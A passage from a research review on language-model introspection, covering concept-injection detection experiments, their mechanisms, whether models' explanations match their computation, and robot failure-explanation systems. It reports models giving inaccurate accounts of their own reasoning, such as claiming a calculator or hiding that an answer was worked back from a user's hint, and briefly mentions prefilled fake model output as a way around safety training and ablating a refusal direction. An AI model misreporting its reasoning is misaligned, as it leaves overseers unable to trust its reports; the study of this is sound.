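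To rule this out, Lindsey injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The model did not answer "yes" more often. Lederman and Mahowald obtained similar results with most of their own 20 questions, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia, although Qwen became much more likely to claim a special interest in fruits. They also used the model's intermediate layers to estimate whether it was closer to answering "yes" or "no", and found that injections generally favoured "no" on these questions.

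But these controls may be too easy. A model could be far more certain about the size of Australia than about whether someone has tampered with its activations, so the same loss of confidence might change only its answer about tampering. Godet raised a related concern in 2025, summarised in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Injections shifted Mistral-22B towards "yes" about as much on the introspective question as on questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

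Lederman and Mahowald therefore tried questions that resembled the original more closely. They kept the explanation that half the trials were controls but asked, for example, whether Qwen now felt as though it had hands. At one setting, it answered yes in 29% of trials. It also answered yes in 16.3% of trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. They also asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, about which Qwen had no information. At many layers, it answered yes about as often as it did when asked about itself.

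At the layers where Qwen's reports about itself clearly outnumbered its reports about another model, it still claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it affirmed any of the absurd claims. So a push towards "yes" doesn't explain all of the reported detections, but it could explain a good share of them. The highest rate, 53.9%, may therefore overstate how often Qwen actually detected an injected thought.

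Tests without a yes-or-no question avoid much of this problem. Godet later found that Mistral could still detect injections above chance on such a task. A model that had only become less confident might answer at random, but that wouldn't make it pick the right answer out of ten more often than chance.

### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues studied the internal mechanism Gemma 3 27B uses to detect an injected concept. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model detected about 39% of the injections at the strength the researchers usually used.

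To find out which parts of the network mattered, the researchers replaced the output of one part at a time with its average value on trials where the model's internal state had not been changed. Doing this to one processing block in layer 45 reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop they found. They then used transcoders, which are separately trained to approximate such a block and break its computation into thousands of features, each responding to a particular kind of input.

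The transcoders revealed a process with two stages:

1. Hundreds of thousands of features in the layers just after the injection respond to it weakly. Macar and colleagues call these evidence carriers. Some respond to particular subjects, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others to general features of informal writing, such as interjections.
2. Together, the evidence carriers suppress a smaller set of features in later layers, called gates. A gate is most active when nobody has injected anything, and it pushes the model towards answering "no". When the evidence carriers suppress it, the model can answer "yes".

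When the researchers reset the 200 most important gates to their activity on untouched trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To test identification separately, they started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it name the concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and identification evidently rely on largely different parts of the network, which fits the results on wrong guesses.

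The circuit also provides evidence that injecting a pattern does not simply push the model towards answering "yes". For 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, injecting the difference between the two concepts triggered detection whichever concept was subtracted from the other. A pattern and its exact opposite could not both trigger detection if it depended on how far a pattern pointed in one particular direction. The network appears to respond to departures from its usual state in any direction.

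This is like knowing that a room has changed without being able to say how. The gates receive many small signs that the state is abnormal, but they pass on mainly the fact that it is abnormal.

### How training affects detection

Gemma could not detect injections before post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting network into an assistant. The earlier version reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one, so its reports did not indicate whether an injection had occurred.

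The timing of the change is clearer in OLMo-3.1-32B, because its developers published a copy of the model after every stage of training. Training on examples of good answers left the model with many false alarms. It first detected injections with almost no false alarms after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. When Macar and colleagues repeated this step, the detection rate was 14.4 points above the false-alarm rate, whereas training on only the better answers left the detection rate 13.5 points below the false-alarm rate.

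Post-training can also hide the ability. Many models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, much as they learn to refuse harmful requests. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that controls refusals, then tested the model with weaker injections. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model detected the injection and named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

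Detections rose far more than false alarms, so the model had not simply become more likely to say yes. But it correctly identified far fewer of the changes than it detected. A robot altered in this way might report many more internal faults but still misdescribe most of them.

The researchers improved detection even more by training a single pattern and adding it to the model's activations on every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 74.7 points with no false alarms. The pattern is the same on every trial, so it can't indicate whether a concept has been injected. It seems to make the model more likely to report what its network already registers.

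In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2026) trained the network's weights to detect injections. Macar and colleagues report that this achieved up to 95.5% detection and 71.2% identification on new concepts, again with no false alarms. The training also made the model worse at refusing harmful requests. Singh and colleagues set such results aside because training may give a model a mechanism for this one task instead of revealing a general ability. A robot maker might accept such a mechanism if it also responded to the robot's natural errors, but training on injected concepts doesn't guarantee that it would.

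Models can also deny an injection that is still detectable in their activations. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen and Llama answered "no" on injection trials, their middle layers favoured "yes" far more than on trials without an injection, before later layers reversed this. Macar and colleagues describe a similar finding from *Latent Introspection* (2026), by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who injected a concept only during the first turn of a conversation and asked about it in the second, so the model had to rely on stored activations. The model reported the injection in 0.3% of trials, but in 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

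### A prompt that imitates an injection

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are both true on injection trials and both false on trials without an injection. A model that could detect only unusual states would therefore do as well as one that could detect tampering.

Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, meant to put the model in an unusual state without directly altering its activations. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept, which may well produce such a state.

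The models first chose between the original two options, an injected thought or no intervention. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections with very few false alarms on untouched trials, but they also frequently reported an injected thought when the prompt had told them to be obsessed.

This mistake is not very damaging by itself. The model had to choose between "injected thought" and "nothing", and somebody had used an unusual sentence to put a concept into its processing. A person in the same position might also choose "injected thought" as the closer answer.

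The researchers then added a third option, manipulation through the text. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose activation tampering disproportionately often. Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three. These failures are more serious because the models could read the manipulative sentence in the prompt.

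Singh and colleagues claim only that success with two options is not evidence that a model monitors its own activations. The results don't show that the models lack access to their internal states. Qwen's tendency to choose "nothing" suggests that the longer list of options may have disrupted a fragile ability, and the models' answers also depended on the wording of the prompt.

### Finding the injection among ten words

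In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models where an injection had happened. The model is given ten labelled words and has to give the label of the word whose activations the researchers altered, or answer "none". The text is identical on every trial. The researchers take the answer from the model's scores for its first piece of output, so the model can't draw on anything it has already written, and they don't need another model to judge the response.

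The experiment used six ways of labelling the words, with digits, letters or number words, each in normal or shuffled order. Choosing a position at random would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" on untouched trials | "None" on untouched trials, worst labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% | 50% |

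The models did much better than chance at finding the injection, even though they are far smaller than those in the earlier studies. Random patterns of the same size did not produce this result, so the models weren't just finding the word with the largest disturbance. However, Zou and colleagues tested only the concepts that had worked best in a preliminary round. Some labellings also produced many false alarms. With shuffled digits, Llama named a position in 87% of the trials with no injection.

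The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it names.

To separate these roles, the researchers set the gate heads to their outputs from a trial with an injection at one word, and the router heads to their outputs from a trial with an injection at a different word. The models named the word from the router heads' trial in 38–40% of cases and the one from the gate heads' trial in only 3–5%. When they instead set the gate heads to their outputs from a trial with no injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still had the position information.

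Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head was critical for detection in Gemma. Part of their disagreement with Zou and colleagues probably comes from the tasks. Macar and colleagues injected a concept across the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, whereas Zou and colleagues altered one earlier word, so attention heads had to carry the information forward. The gates in the two studies also work differently. In Gemma 3 27B, the gate features promote "no" until an injection suppresses them, while the gate heads in Zou and colleagues' study promote a report in response to an injection.

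Some concepts were easier to locate than others, mainly because the gate heads were better aligned with the changes those concepts caused. The size of the changes mattered less. A network could therefore fail to report a large internal fault if its reporting mechanism wasn't suited to detecting it.

### Does noticing an anomaly count as introspection?

Lindsey suggests that a model might detect injections with a mechanism that responds when activations differ from their expected values. He thinks this mechanism would have to be fairly sophisticated, because what is normal depends on the prompt. It must also have developed for some other purpose, since nobody injects concepts during ordinary training. One possible purpose is detecting text that a user has written and presented as the model's own output, which is a common way to get around its safety training.

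Singh and colleagues think that calling this introspection claims too much, because an anomaly detector could respond to a strange state without representing it as the model's own. They also concede that a system might monitor its own states without knowing whether text or tampering had caused them. Their three-way test therefore can't settle the matter, since a model might have second-order representations and still fail, or might pass only because it had learned to recognise the signature of an injection.

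Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective, if the report of the internal change meets Lindsey's criteria. They argue that their task meets these criteria because adding the pattern for "volcanoes" has no obvious tendency to produce the answer "6". When they put the concept word itself among the ten words without changing any activations, the models rarely picked it out.

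This control partly answers the objection by showing that the models weren't just looking for a particular word. But an ordinary word in a list is much less strange than an instruction to be obsessed with something, so the models might still confuse text with tampering in a harder version of the test. Reporting the right position also doesn't require a second-order representation.

Lederman and Mahowald initially argued that Qwen had direct access to the injection, because at some layers it reported injections into itself far more often than injections into another model. They then noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they wrote similarly long prompts about Qwen, it reported injections at those layers less often too. Qwen still tended to report more injections into itself in a shorter version of the test, but they no longer put much weight on the difference.

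On the evidence so far, some models can detect unusual changes in their activations that an outsider couldn't find in the text, so they have a limited form of privileged access. It is much less clear whether they represent these changes as facts about themselves. For someone trying to repair a robot, the bigger problem is that the signal carries so little information about what went wrong.

### From injected words to the wrong cup

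None of these experiments altered a model's representation of an image or tested a Claude model newer than Opus 4.1. A robot's colour judgment might be easier or harder to monitor than an injected word, so any conclusion about pointing is an extrapolation.

Suppose a brief disturbance in the constructed robot's activations made it give the green cup's coordinates. If its network works like Qwen's, it might detect that something was wrong but have little information about what. If asked for the cause, it could then name the shadow because that is a typical answer to that kind of question, which is also why Qwen named apples. The robot's implied claim that it had made an error would depend on its internal state, but its explanation, "because of the shadow", would be made up.

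The person's complaint could hide this. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, placing the concept word in the transcript improved identification much more than detection. A person who says "that's the green one" gives the robot similar help. Its explanation will then mention the right cup, and may seem more informed than one it would have given without the complaint.

The robot's network may have registered a fault even if the robot denies it, because later layers can suppress signals from earlier ones. An engineer might recover some of these signals by changing the prompt or training the robot to report them, but she would also have to count how often the robot reports faults that haven't occurred.

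The error the robot describes may be the hardest for it to detect. If its network confidently encodes the green cup as blue, its internal state may look much like its state when it correctly sees a blue cup. If so, a mechanism that responds to anomalies would miss the error.

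## Comparing explanations with the computation behind the answer

When the robot makes a confident mistake, there may be nothing unusual for it to detect, but an engineer can still look for the cause without the robot's help. If she traces what led the network to select the green cup, she can compare her findings with the robot's explanation about the shadow. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for a few simple tasks, including addition.

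### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

To find out what had produced "95", the researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features, the kind of tool that Macar and colleagues later used to study injected concepts. They then drew an attribution graph, a map of how these features influence one another and the answer. The graph contained two paths that ran in parallel:

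- On the rough path, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
- On the precise path, features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

The network combined the two results. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones column. The paths in the graph have no carry step, and the 9 in "95" comes from the rough estimate. So the model's explanation was right that 6 and 9 fix the last digit, but wrong about where the tens digit came from.

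The difference would matter if the model made a mistake. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A network that works as the graph suggests could also get 85 if its rough path produced 89 instead of 92, because 89 is closer to 85 than to 95. If the model then said "I forgot to carry the 1", its explanation would be false even though it fit the error.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do sums without such guidance. This is plausible, though the researchers traced only the answer "95", not the sentence about carrying. The model may also have taken "how did you get that?" as a request to justify the answer. A person who remembers that 6 × 7 is 42 might respond to the same question by adding up sevens.

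### Working backwards from a hint

In a planted-hint experiment, researchers include a suggested answer in the question, then check whether it affects the model and whether the model's written reasoning reveals this. Turpin and colleagues argued in an early paper on this problem, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), that a model's stated reasoning need not reveal what determined its answer.

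Lindsey and colleagues traced how a hint affected Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and then multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand as 4. In the graph, features for the suggested answer and the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The model gave 0.8 as the cosine, although it had worked backwards from the hint to get it.

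When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model's answer moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. They also gave the model misleading suggestions on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which it can compute, and it still reached the correct answer every time.

The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76. Someone who checked the model's working with a calculator might think the model had rounded the number, when it had really taken the number from the user.

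These examples are successes, but the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graph describes a simplified copy of the network, with gaps where the copy and the original differ. It also doesn't explain how the network directs its attention, so it can't show why the model attended to the hint. Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand the graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

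A step's absence from a graph is therefore weaker evidence than its presence. One of the gaps could contain a carried digit, although the two paths are enough to produce 95 without it. Interventions support the precise path. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also responds when the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

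### Leaving out a cause and making one up

Without the hint, the model claimed to have found the cosine with a calculator. It had no calculator, so it had invented this cause. Explanations can also mislead by leaving out a real cause. If the shadow and an earlier remark about "the blue one" both contributed to the constructed robot's error, "because of the shadow" would be true but incomplete. If the shadow had made no difference, that explanation would also be invented.

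An experimenter can identify an omission only if she knows that the omitted cause affected the answer. She can plant a hint, compare the model's answers with and without it, and count how often the explanation mentions it. This count doesn't measure how often the model invents steps, since a model could mention every hint and still falsely claim to have used a calculator. Some omissions are also harmless. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to explain the sum "briefly", so it had to leave something out.

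A researcher who suspects that an explanation is made up has to show that the stated cause wasn't at work. This is trivial if the stated cause is a calculator the system didn't have, and fairly easy if it is a shadow, because she can remove the shadow from the picture. A carried digit is much harder to rule out, because she can't remove a step inside the network until she knows where to look.

The two failures also mislead a repair engineer in different ways. If the robot invents a shadow, she might buy a better lamp that the robot doesn't need. If it leaves out the earlier remark, she might fix a real problem with the lighting and then find that the robot still picks the wrong cup.

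### Details that never reach the answer

Another possibility is that part of the network had the right information despite the error in perception. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues reported in *Hidden in plain sight* (2025) that vision-language models fail to use visual representations they already have. When such a model answers "I couldn't see it", that may be true of whatever produces its words but false of the system as a whole. Similarly, DB, the patient with blindsight, reported seeing nothing but still pointed towards the light.

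Suppose an engineer trains a probe on the constructed robot's activations, and it outputs "green" at the moment the robot pointed at the green cup. This shows that information about the cup's colour is present in the activations, but the network may never have used it to choose a cup. The colour is also in the camera image, and a probe trained on the raw pixels could probably detect it there. The probe's output is therefore not enough to conclude that the robot knew the cup's colour and misreported its own mistake.

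Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, used probes to predict where a model would fail. They asked four open vision-language models factual questions about pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings, logos, plants and animals. To answer, a model has to recognise what is in the picture and then recall a fact about it. The researchers sorted each model's results with a series of tests:

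1. Does the model recognise the subject? It had to say yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones.
2. If it doesn't, did it recognise the subject before the researchers blurred or otherwise damaged the picture?
3. If it does recognise the subject, does it answer the original question correctly?
4. If its answer is wrong, does it succeed when the question names the subject?

One model, for example, recognised the pale tussock moth in a picture but answered that it was native to the east coast of North America, when it comes from Europe and Asia. If the model had said it misidentified the moth, it would have been wrong about the cause of its mistake. In another case, the model placed the Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, in Beijing because it had mistaken the building for the Forbidden City. An explanation like the robot's ("I mistook one for the other") would have been right there.

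On the questions about plants and animals, between 51% and 64% of all the models' attempts failed even though the model recognised the subject and the question named it. Another 13–21% failed at first but succeeded once the question contained the name. To explain this second group, Vo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models recognise the subject too late in the network to retrieve stored facts about it.

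The researchers then trained probes to predict the result of each test from the model's activations before it started its answer. The scores below combine how many of the relevant cases a probe finds with how many of the cases it flags are relevant. Random guessing scores roughly the share of relevant cases, so the baseline for each probe is the last column, not 50.

| What the probe predicted | Best average score | Random guessing |
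|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether damage to the picture caused a failure to recognise it | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the model answers correctly after recognising it | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether naming the subject corrects a wrong answer | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The most impressive score, 97.0, is probably the least informative. All the pictures in the damaged group had added blur, noise or compression, while those in the comparison group were clean, so the probe could have reached that score by detecting the damage, whether or not it had anything to do with how the model failed. The 62.7 is more interesting, because standard measures of uncertainty in the finished answer scored at most 31.4 on average, hardly better than guessing. This suggests that the activations contained signs of failure that were mostly absent from the answer.

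Vo and colleagues also used the predicted failures to choose a remedy, such as repairing the picture or rewriting the question, which raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. However, GPT-5 carried out the remedies, and in most settings the largest gain came from cases where it supplied the missing facts. The experiment shows that the predictions can be useful, but much of the gain was due to GPT-5.

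An engineer could write similar tests for the cups, such as asking the robot whether the cup under the shelf is blue. But a model that recognises a moth when someone offers its name may not have recognised it while answering the original question. Vo and colleagues therefore treat their categories as practical diagnoses, not as the true causes of individual errors, and a robot's explanation could be right even if it disagreed with such a diagnosis.

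### Swapping the picture in memory

To show that a model uses visual information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes too. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the numbers that serve as a model's memory of a picture. The model stores these numbers for each part of the picture and can use them again whenever it writes another word.

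In the main task, Qwen2.5-VL-32B saw a scene of coloured shapes and was given the correct answer to a question about which quarter of the picture contained a certain object. It then had to count the objects of another colour in that quarter. Knowing that the object was in the lower left didn't help it count them, because the earlier answer contained no information about other colours. The model reasoned in writing before giving its count.

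Partway through that reasoning, the researchers replaced the stored image with one from a picture in which they had recoloured the relevant objects, which changed the correct count. They left the text unchanged. The model's answers shifted towards the new picture's count when the swap came before it had written down the colours, but not when it had already written enough to determine the count. Replacing the stored image with an identical copy changed nothing, so the swap itself wasn't disrupting the model.

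This is better evidence than a probe can give, because the model's count followed the colours in its memory. It may also explain why the models in VisualSwap so often relied on their old notes. Once a model has written down what it needs, the picture may have little further influence on its answer.

Osaka and colleagues don't claim that writing the colours down caused the change. By that point, the model may already have computed a count, or copied the colours into other parts of its internal state. The swaps also involved only one model and artificial scenes, and nobody asked the model to explain its answers.

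Another of their experiments bears on whether a transcript can replace the internal state. They replayed the same first 64 tokens of the model's reasoning with and without letting the model draw on the image while it processed the question. They then cut off access to the image for the rest of the answer. When the replayed text came from a run with full access, the cutoff lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points (from 87% to 81%) if the model had been able to draw on the image while processing the question, and by 14 points (from 80% to 66%) if it hadn't.

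Someone who read only those 64 tokens could not have told the two conditions apart, so the model's internal state held information that affected its later answers and was missing from the text. The model could therefore have the privileged access that Song and colleagues require for introspection, although a model could use such information to count shapes without being able to report it.

### Which internal states can a model put into words?

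Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes evidence that Claude can report only a small part of what its network represents. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a tool for finding that part, the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change in the network's state would affect its final state at the same point in the text and at later points, and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts:

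$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $t'$ is that position or a later one, and $W_U$ converts a final state into a score for every word (strictly, every token) in the vocabulary. The lens lists the words that a state tends to make the model output, now or later. The paper calls the states built from a few of these word patterns the J-space.

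In one experiment, Claude had to think of a sport silently and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before Claude answered. When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with one for rugby, Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby. The report evidently depended on the pattern, but it was wrong about what had happened, because Claude had picked soccer before the replacement.

In another experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The network still had the correct language for writing, while its reports and reasoning about the language used the altered pattern.

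A pointing robot could be split in the same way. Its coordinates might depend on a representation of colour outside the J-space, while its explanation depends on one inside the J-space. It could then sincerely report that the cup had looked blue, even though the representation that guided its pointing encoded green. This resembles the case of DF, who could post a card through a slot but couldn't describe the slot's angle. It is still unknown whether this split occurs in pointing, because these experiments used language tasks.

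According to Anthropic, the J-space holds at most a few dozen concepts at once and accounts for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity. When the researchers removed its contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. So much of what determines an answer may be hard for the model to report, even if it is honest.

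The experiments are weaker evidence that Claude knows what it is thinking. The lens selects patterns because they make the model likely to say particular words, so it is not surprising that changing them changes what the model says. When the researchers injected "lightning", Claude reported an injected thought about lightning, but the pattern may have only supplied the word, as Lederman and Mahowald suspected of earlier injections. More surprisingly, Claude also reasons with these patterns. When the researchers replaced an unspoken "spider" with "ant", Claude's answer to a question about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6.

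The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. A confusion between "blue" and "green" might show up clearly because both are common words, but a slight error in a cup's position might not, since no single word describes it.

### A shared source for choosing and reporting

Researchers can check answers about Claude's sport or the number of coloured shapes. To judge a report they can't check, they would need a sign inside the network that the report and the behaviour have a common cause. Atkinson and colleagues looked for such a sign in models trained to shop for invented characters. They found that the parts of the network that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped more in models that reported accurately than in those that didn't.

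Their other results suggest where inaccurate reporters go wrong. In a 64-layer network, both groups relied most on layer 38 for reporting. The accurate reporters also relied most on layer 38 for choosing, but the inaccurate ones relied most on layer 49. If the network forms its reports around layer 38, a preference stored 11 layers later may come too late to be included. Vo and colleagues cite a similar explanation for models that recognise a subject but can't answer correctly until the question names it.

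To test the overlap, the researchers switched off all of the new training except the parts that mattered most for one task, then measured how much of its effect on the other task remained. Models that reported inaccurately needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. The accurate models' reports therefore depended heavily on the information behind their choices.

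However, all 32 accurate models started from one partly trained model, and all 32 inaccurate ones started from a version 2,000 steps earlier in the same training. Some of the contrast may therefore reflect general differences between the two starting points rather than accuracy. The measure also can't be used to tell reliably whether an individual model is accurate, because scores among the accurate models varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.26) and the average inaccurate model scored only one standard deviation below their mean.

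Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which produces true reports through a process unconnected to its choices. The constructed robot would fit this description if it truthfully said that it had mistaken green for blue, but relied on the photograph and the person's complaint to say so. An engineer who found little overlap between the robot's pointing and its explanation would have some reason to suspect this, but couldn't be sure. A high overlap would be more reassuring, if the measure works for a robot that points at cups.

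## Robots that explain their failures, and a test for introspection in one

Engineers have built several systems that explain why a robot failed. Most rely on cameras, microphones and logs, which an outsider could use just as well, rather than on the activations of the network that failed. Their explanations are often right, and some help the robot finish its task.

### GPT-4 reads the log

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, turned a robot's recordings of a task into text and had GPT-4 explain what went wrong. The process has three stages:

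1. Software identifies the objects in each camera frame, works out how they are arranged (a pot on top of a burner, for example) and matches recorded sounds to a list of labels.
2. It writes a caption whenever the arrangement changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a step of its plan.
3. GPT-4 checks whether each step achieved its goal. If a step failed, GPT-4 reads the captions up to that moment and explains the failure. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan.

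In one case the robot tried to put a pot on the fourth burner at 00:44, but its gripper was empty. GPT-4's explanation was that the robot had dropped the pot at 00:36, on its way to the stove.

Human judges rated the explanations as correct and informative for 88.4% of execution failures and 84.2% of planning failures in simulation. The simulator supplied the true identity and state of every object, so these figures exclude the mistakes a real vision system would add. After an execution failure, a planner completed the task in 79.1% of cases with the explanation and 41.9% without it.

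In the real-world tests, a person steered the arm by remote control and imitated a robot's failures. No network had chosen those movements, so there was no machine state behind the failures to introspect, but the system could still explain them. When Liu and colleagues removed sound from the system's input, the share of execution failures it explained correctly fell by around 20%, because a camera can miss a dropped object that a microphone picks up.

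### Failures on video

In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to judge failures from images alone. It takes a grid of pictures from several cameras at successive moments and outputs whether the robot succeeded and, if not, why. The team made its 49,000 training examples by spoiling successful runs of 79 simulated tasks in seven ways, such as loosening the gripper too early or turning it to the wrong angle.

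One of the seven is nearly identical to the constructed robot's mistake: the robot is told to pick up the red cup and picks up the green one. The software creates this failure by applying the movements planned for one object to another, so the failure involves no confusion between red and green. The correct answer in training is only that the robot acted on the wrong object. A model could give that answer without error and still not help anyone decide whether a real robot had misjudged the colour or misunderstood the request.

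That doesn't matter for many purposes. A planner that receives a report that the gripper is holding the wrong cup can have the robot put the cup down and try again. Across three robot applications, success rates averaged 21.4% higher with AHA's feedback than with feedback from GPT-4 models.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, describe ARMOR, a newer system that also works from video. It has separate outputs for the verdict (success or failure) and the explanation, and it revises its answers over several rounds. The table compares it with Claude 3.7, an older general model that received three worked examples. The verdict columns give the share of correct verdicts, and the explanation columns give another language model's score for how closely the explanation matches a reference.

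| Test set | ARMOR, verdict | ARMOR, explanation | Claude 3.7, verdict | Claude 3.7, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench (simulated) | 0.917 | 0.718 | 0.561 | 0.473 |
| ManiSkill (simulated) | 0.990 | 0.673 | 0.625 | 0.398 |
| Sparrow (warehouse) | 0.733 | 0.503 | 0.650 | 0.407 |
| ARMBench (warehouse) | 0.725 | 0.698 | 0.650 | 0.685 |

ARMOR's lead is large in simulation, where a program generates failures from a short list of templates. The lead is much smaller in real warehouses, where a book's cover can fall off or a bag can spill because the robot lifted it from the bottom. On ARMBench, ARMOR's explanations were only slightly better than Claude's.

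The revisions deserve some suspicion. ARMOR had many more verdicts than explanations to learn from, so its verdicts are usually more reliable, and it tends to change its explanation to match its verdict. On a conference poster, Qi, Wang and colleagues show its answers from three rounds of judging the same video of a robot picking up a hockey stick. Its first answer was that the robot had failed because the gripper was off to one side. Its second was that the robot had succeeded but also that it had failed to close its gripper. Its third was that the robot had succeeded.

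ARMOR also produces several such chains of revisions and keeps the one with the lowest entropy, meaning the one it is most confident about. On RLBench, three rounds raised the explanation score from 0.475 to 0.717. The procedure improves the score by making the answers more consistent and confident, but a good confabulation is also consistent and confident.

All three systems are observer models. They explain a failure without access to the activations of whatever moved the arm. ARMOR doesn't even use force sensors or readings of the robot's joint positions, and Qi, Wang and colleagues leave both to future work.

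### Doubtful labels in a robot's memory

*Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) comes closer to using a model's internal information. It presents UQ-DAAAM, a system for robots that store a caption for each object they pass. Captions made from a distance or in poor light are often wrong. In an example from Science X's *Chimney or squirrel?*, a robot stored a grey chimney in its memory as a squirrel on a roof.

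The system has a vision-language model caption each object from three views, then calculates how doubtful the object is. The calculation uses the average probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the words of caption $i$, and a vector of length 1 that represents the caption's meaning:

$$\gamma_i = e^{\alpha(1-p_i)}, \qquad u = \log\det\left(\Gamma R^{\top}R\,\Gamma + \lambda I\right)$$

The columns of $R$ are the caption vectors, $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights $\gamma_i$, $\alpha$ sets how much word probability matters, and $\lambda$ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The formula is easier to understand with only two captions. If $c$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors (1 means the same direction), then, ignoring $\lambda$,

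$$u \approx \log\left(\gamma_1^2\,\gamma_2^2\,(1-c^2)\right)$$

In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$, both captions have an average word probability of 0.9. The score is about −1.9 if the captions nearly agree ($c = 0.95$) and about 0.4 if they describe quite different things ($c = 0.2$). Lowering both captions' average word probability to 0.5 also raises the score, to about −0.3 when $c = 0.95$.

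When the score passes a threshold, the system captions the object from up to two more views, chosen because the object is large and central in them. A language model then merges the captions. The merged caption may include two possibilities, as it did for a statue that was either a horse or a giraffe.

On seven outdoor recordings, 92.3% of the objects that started above the threshold ended below it. (The news site Infobae gave roughly this figure as a share of all the objects around the robot.) Taking the same number of extra views at random brought only 5.6% below it, but that comparison is lopsided because many random views go to objects that were never in doubt.

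A doubt score below the threshold also doesn't mean the caption is correct. In one case the extra view was much clearer, yet the model still described a bicycle rack as a phone booth with a sliding glass door, and the doubt score fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues point out that several views can consistently support the same mistake. If the constructed robot's model confidently captioned the green cup as blue from every angle, the score would be extremely low and the system would not take another view.

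The more useful result is the rise in accuracy, from 71.1% to 76.1%, on questions about what the robot had seen. The system used word probabilities from inside the captioning model, which someone reading only the captions wouldn't have, and the agreement between captions, which any reader could check. When the researchers left the word probabilities out of the score they used to choose objects, accuracy was still 75.2%. The 0.9-point difference is no larger than the standard deviation across three runs of the full system. So on this task, an outsider with the captions could have achieved nearly all of the improvement.

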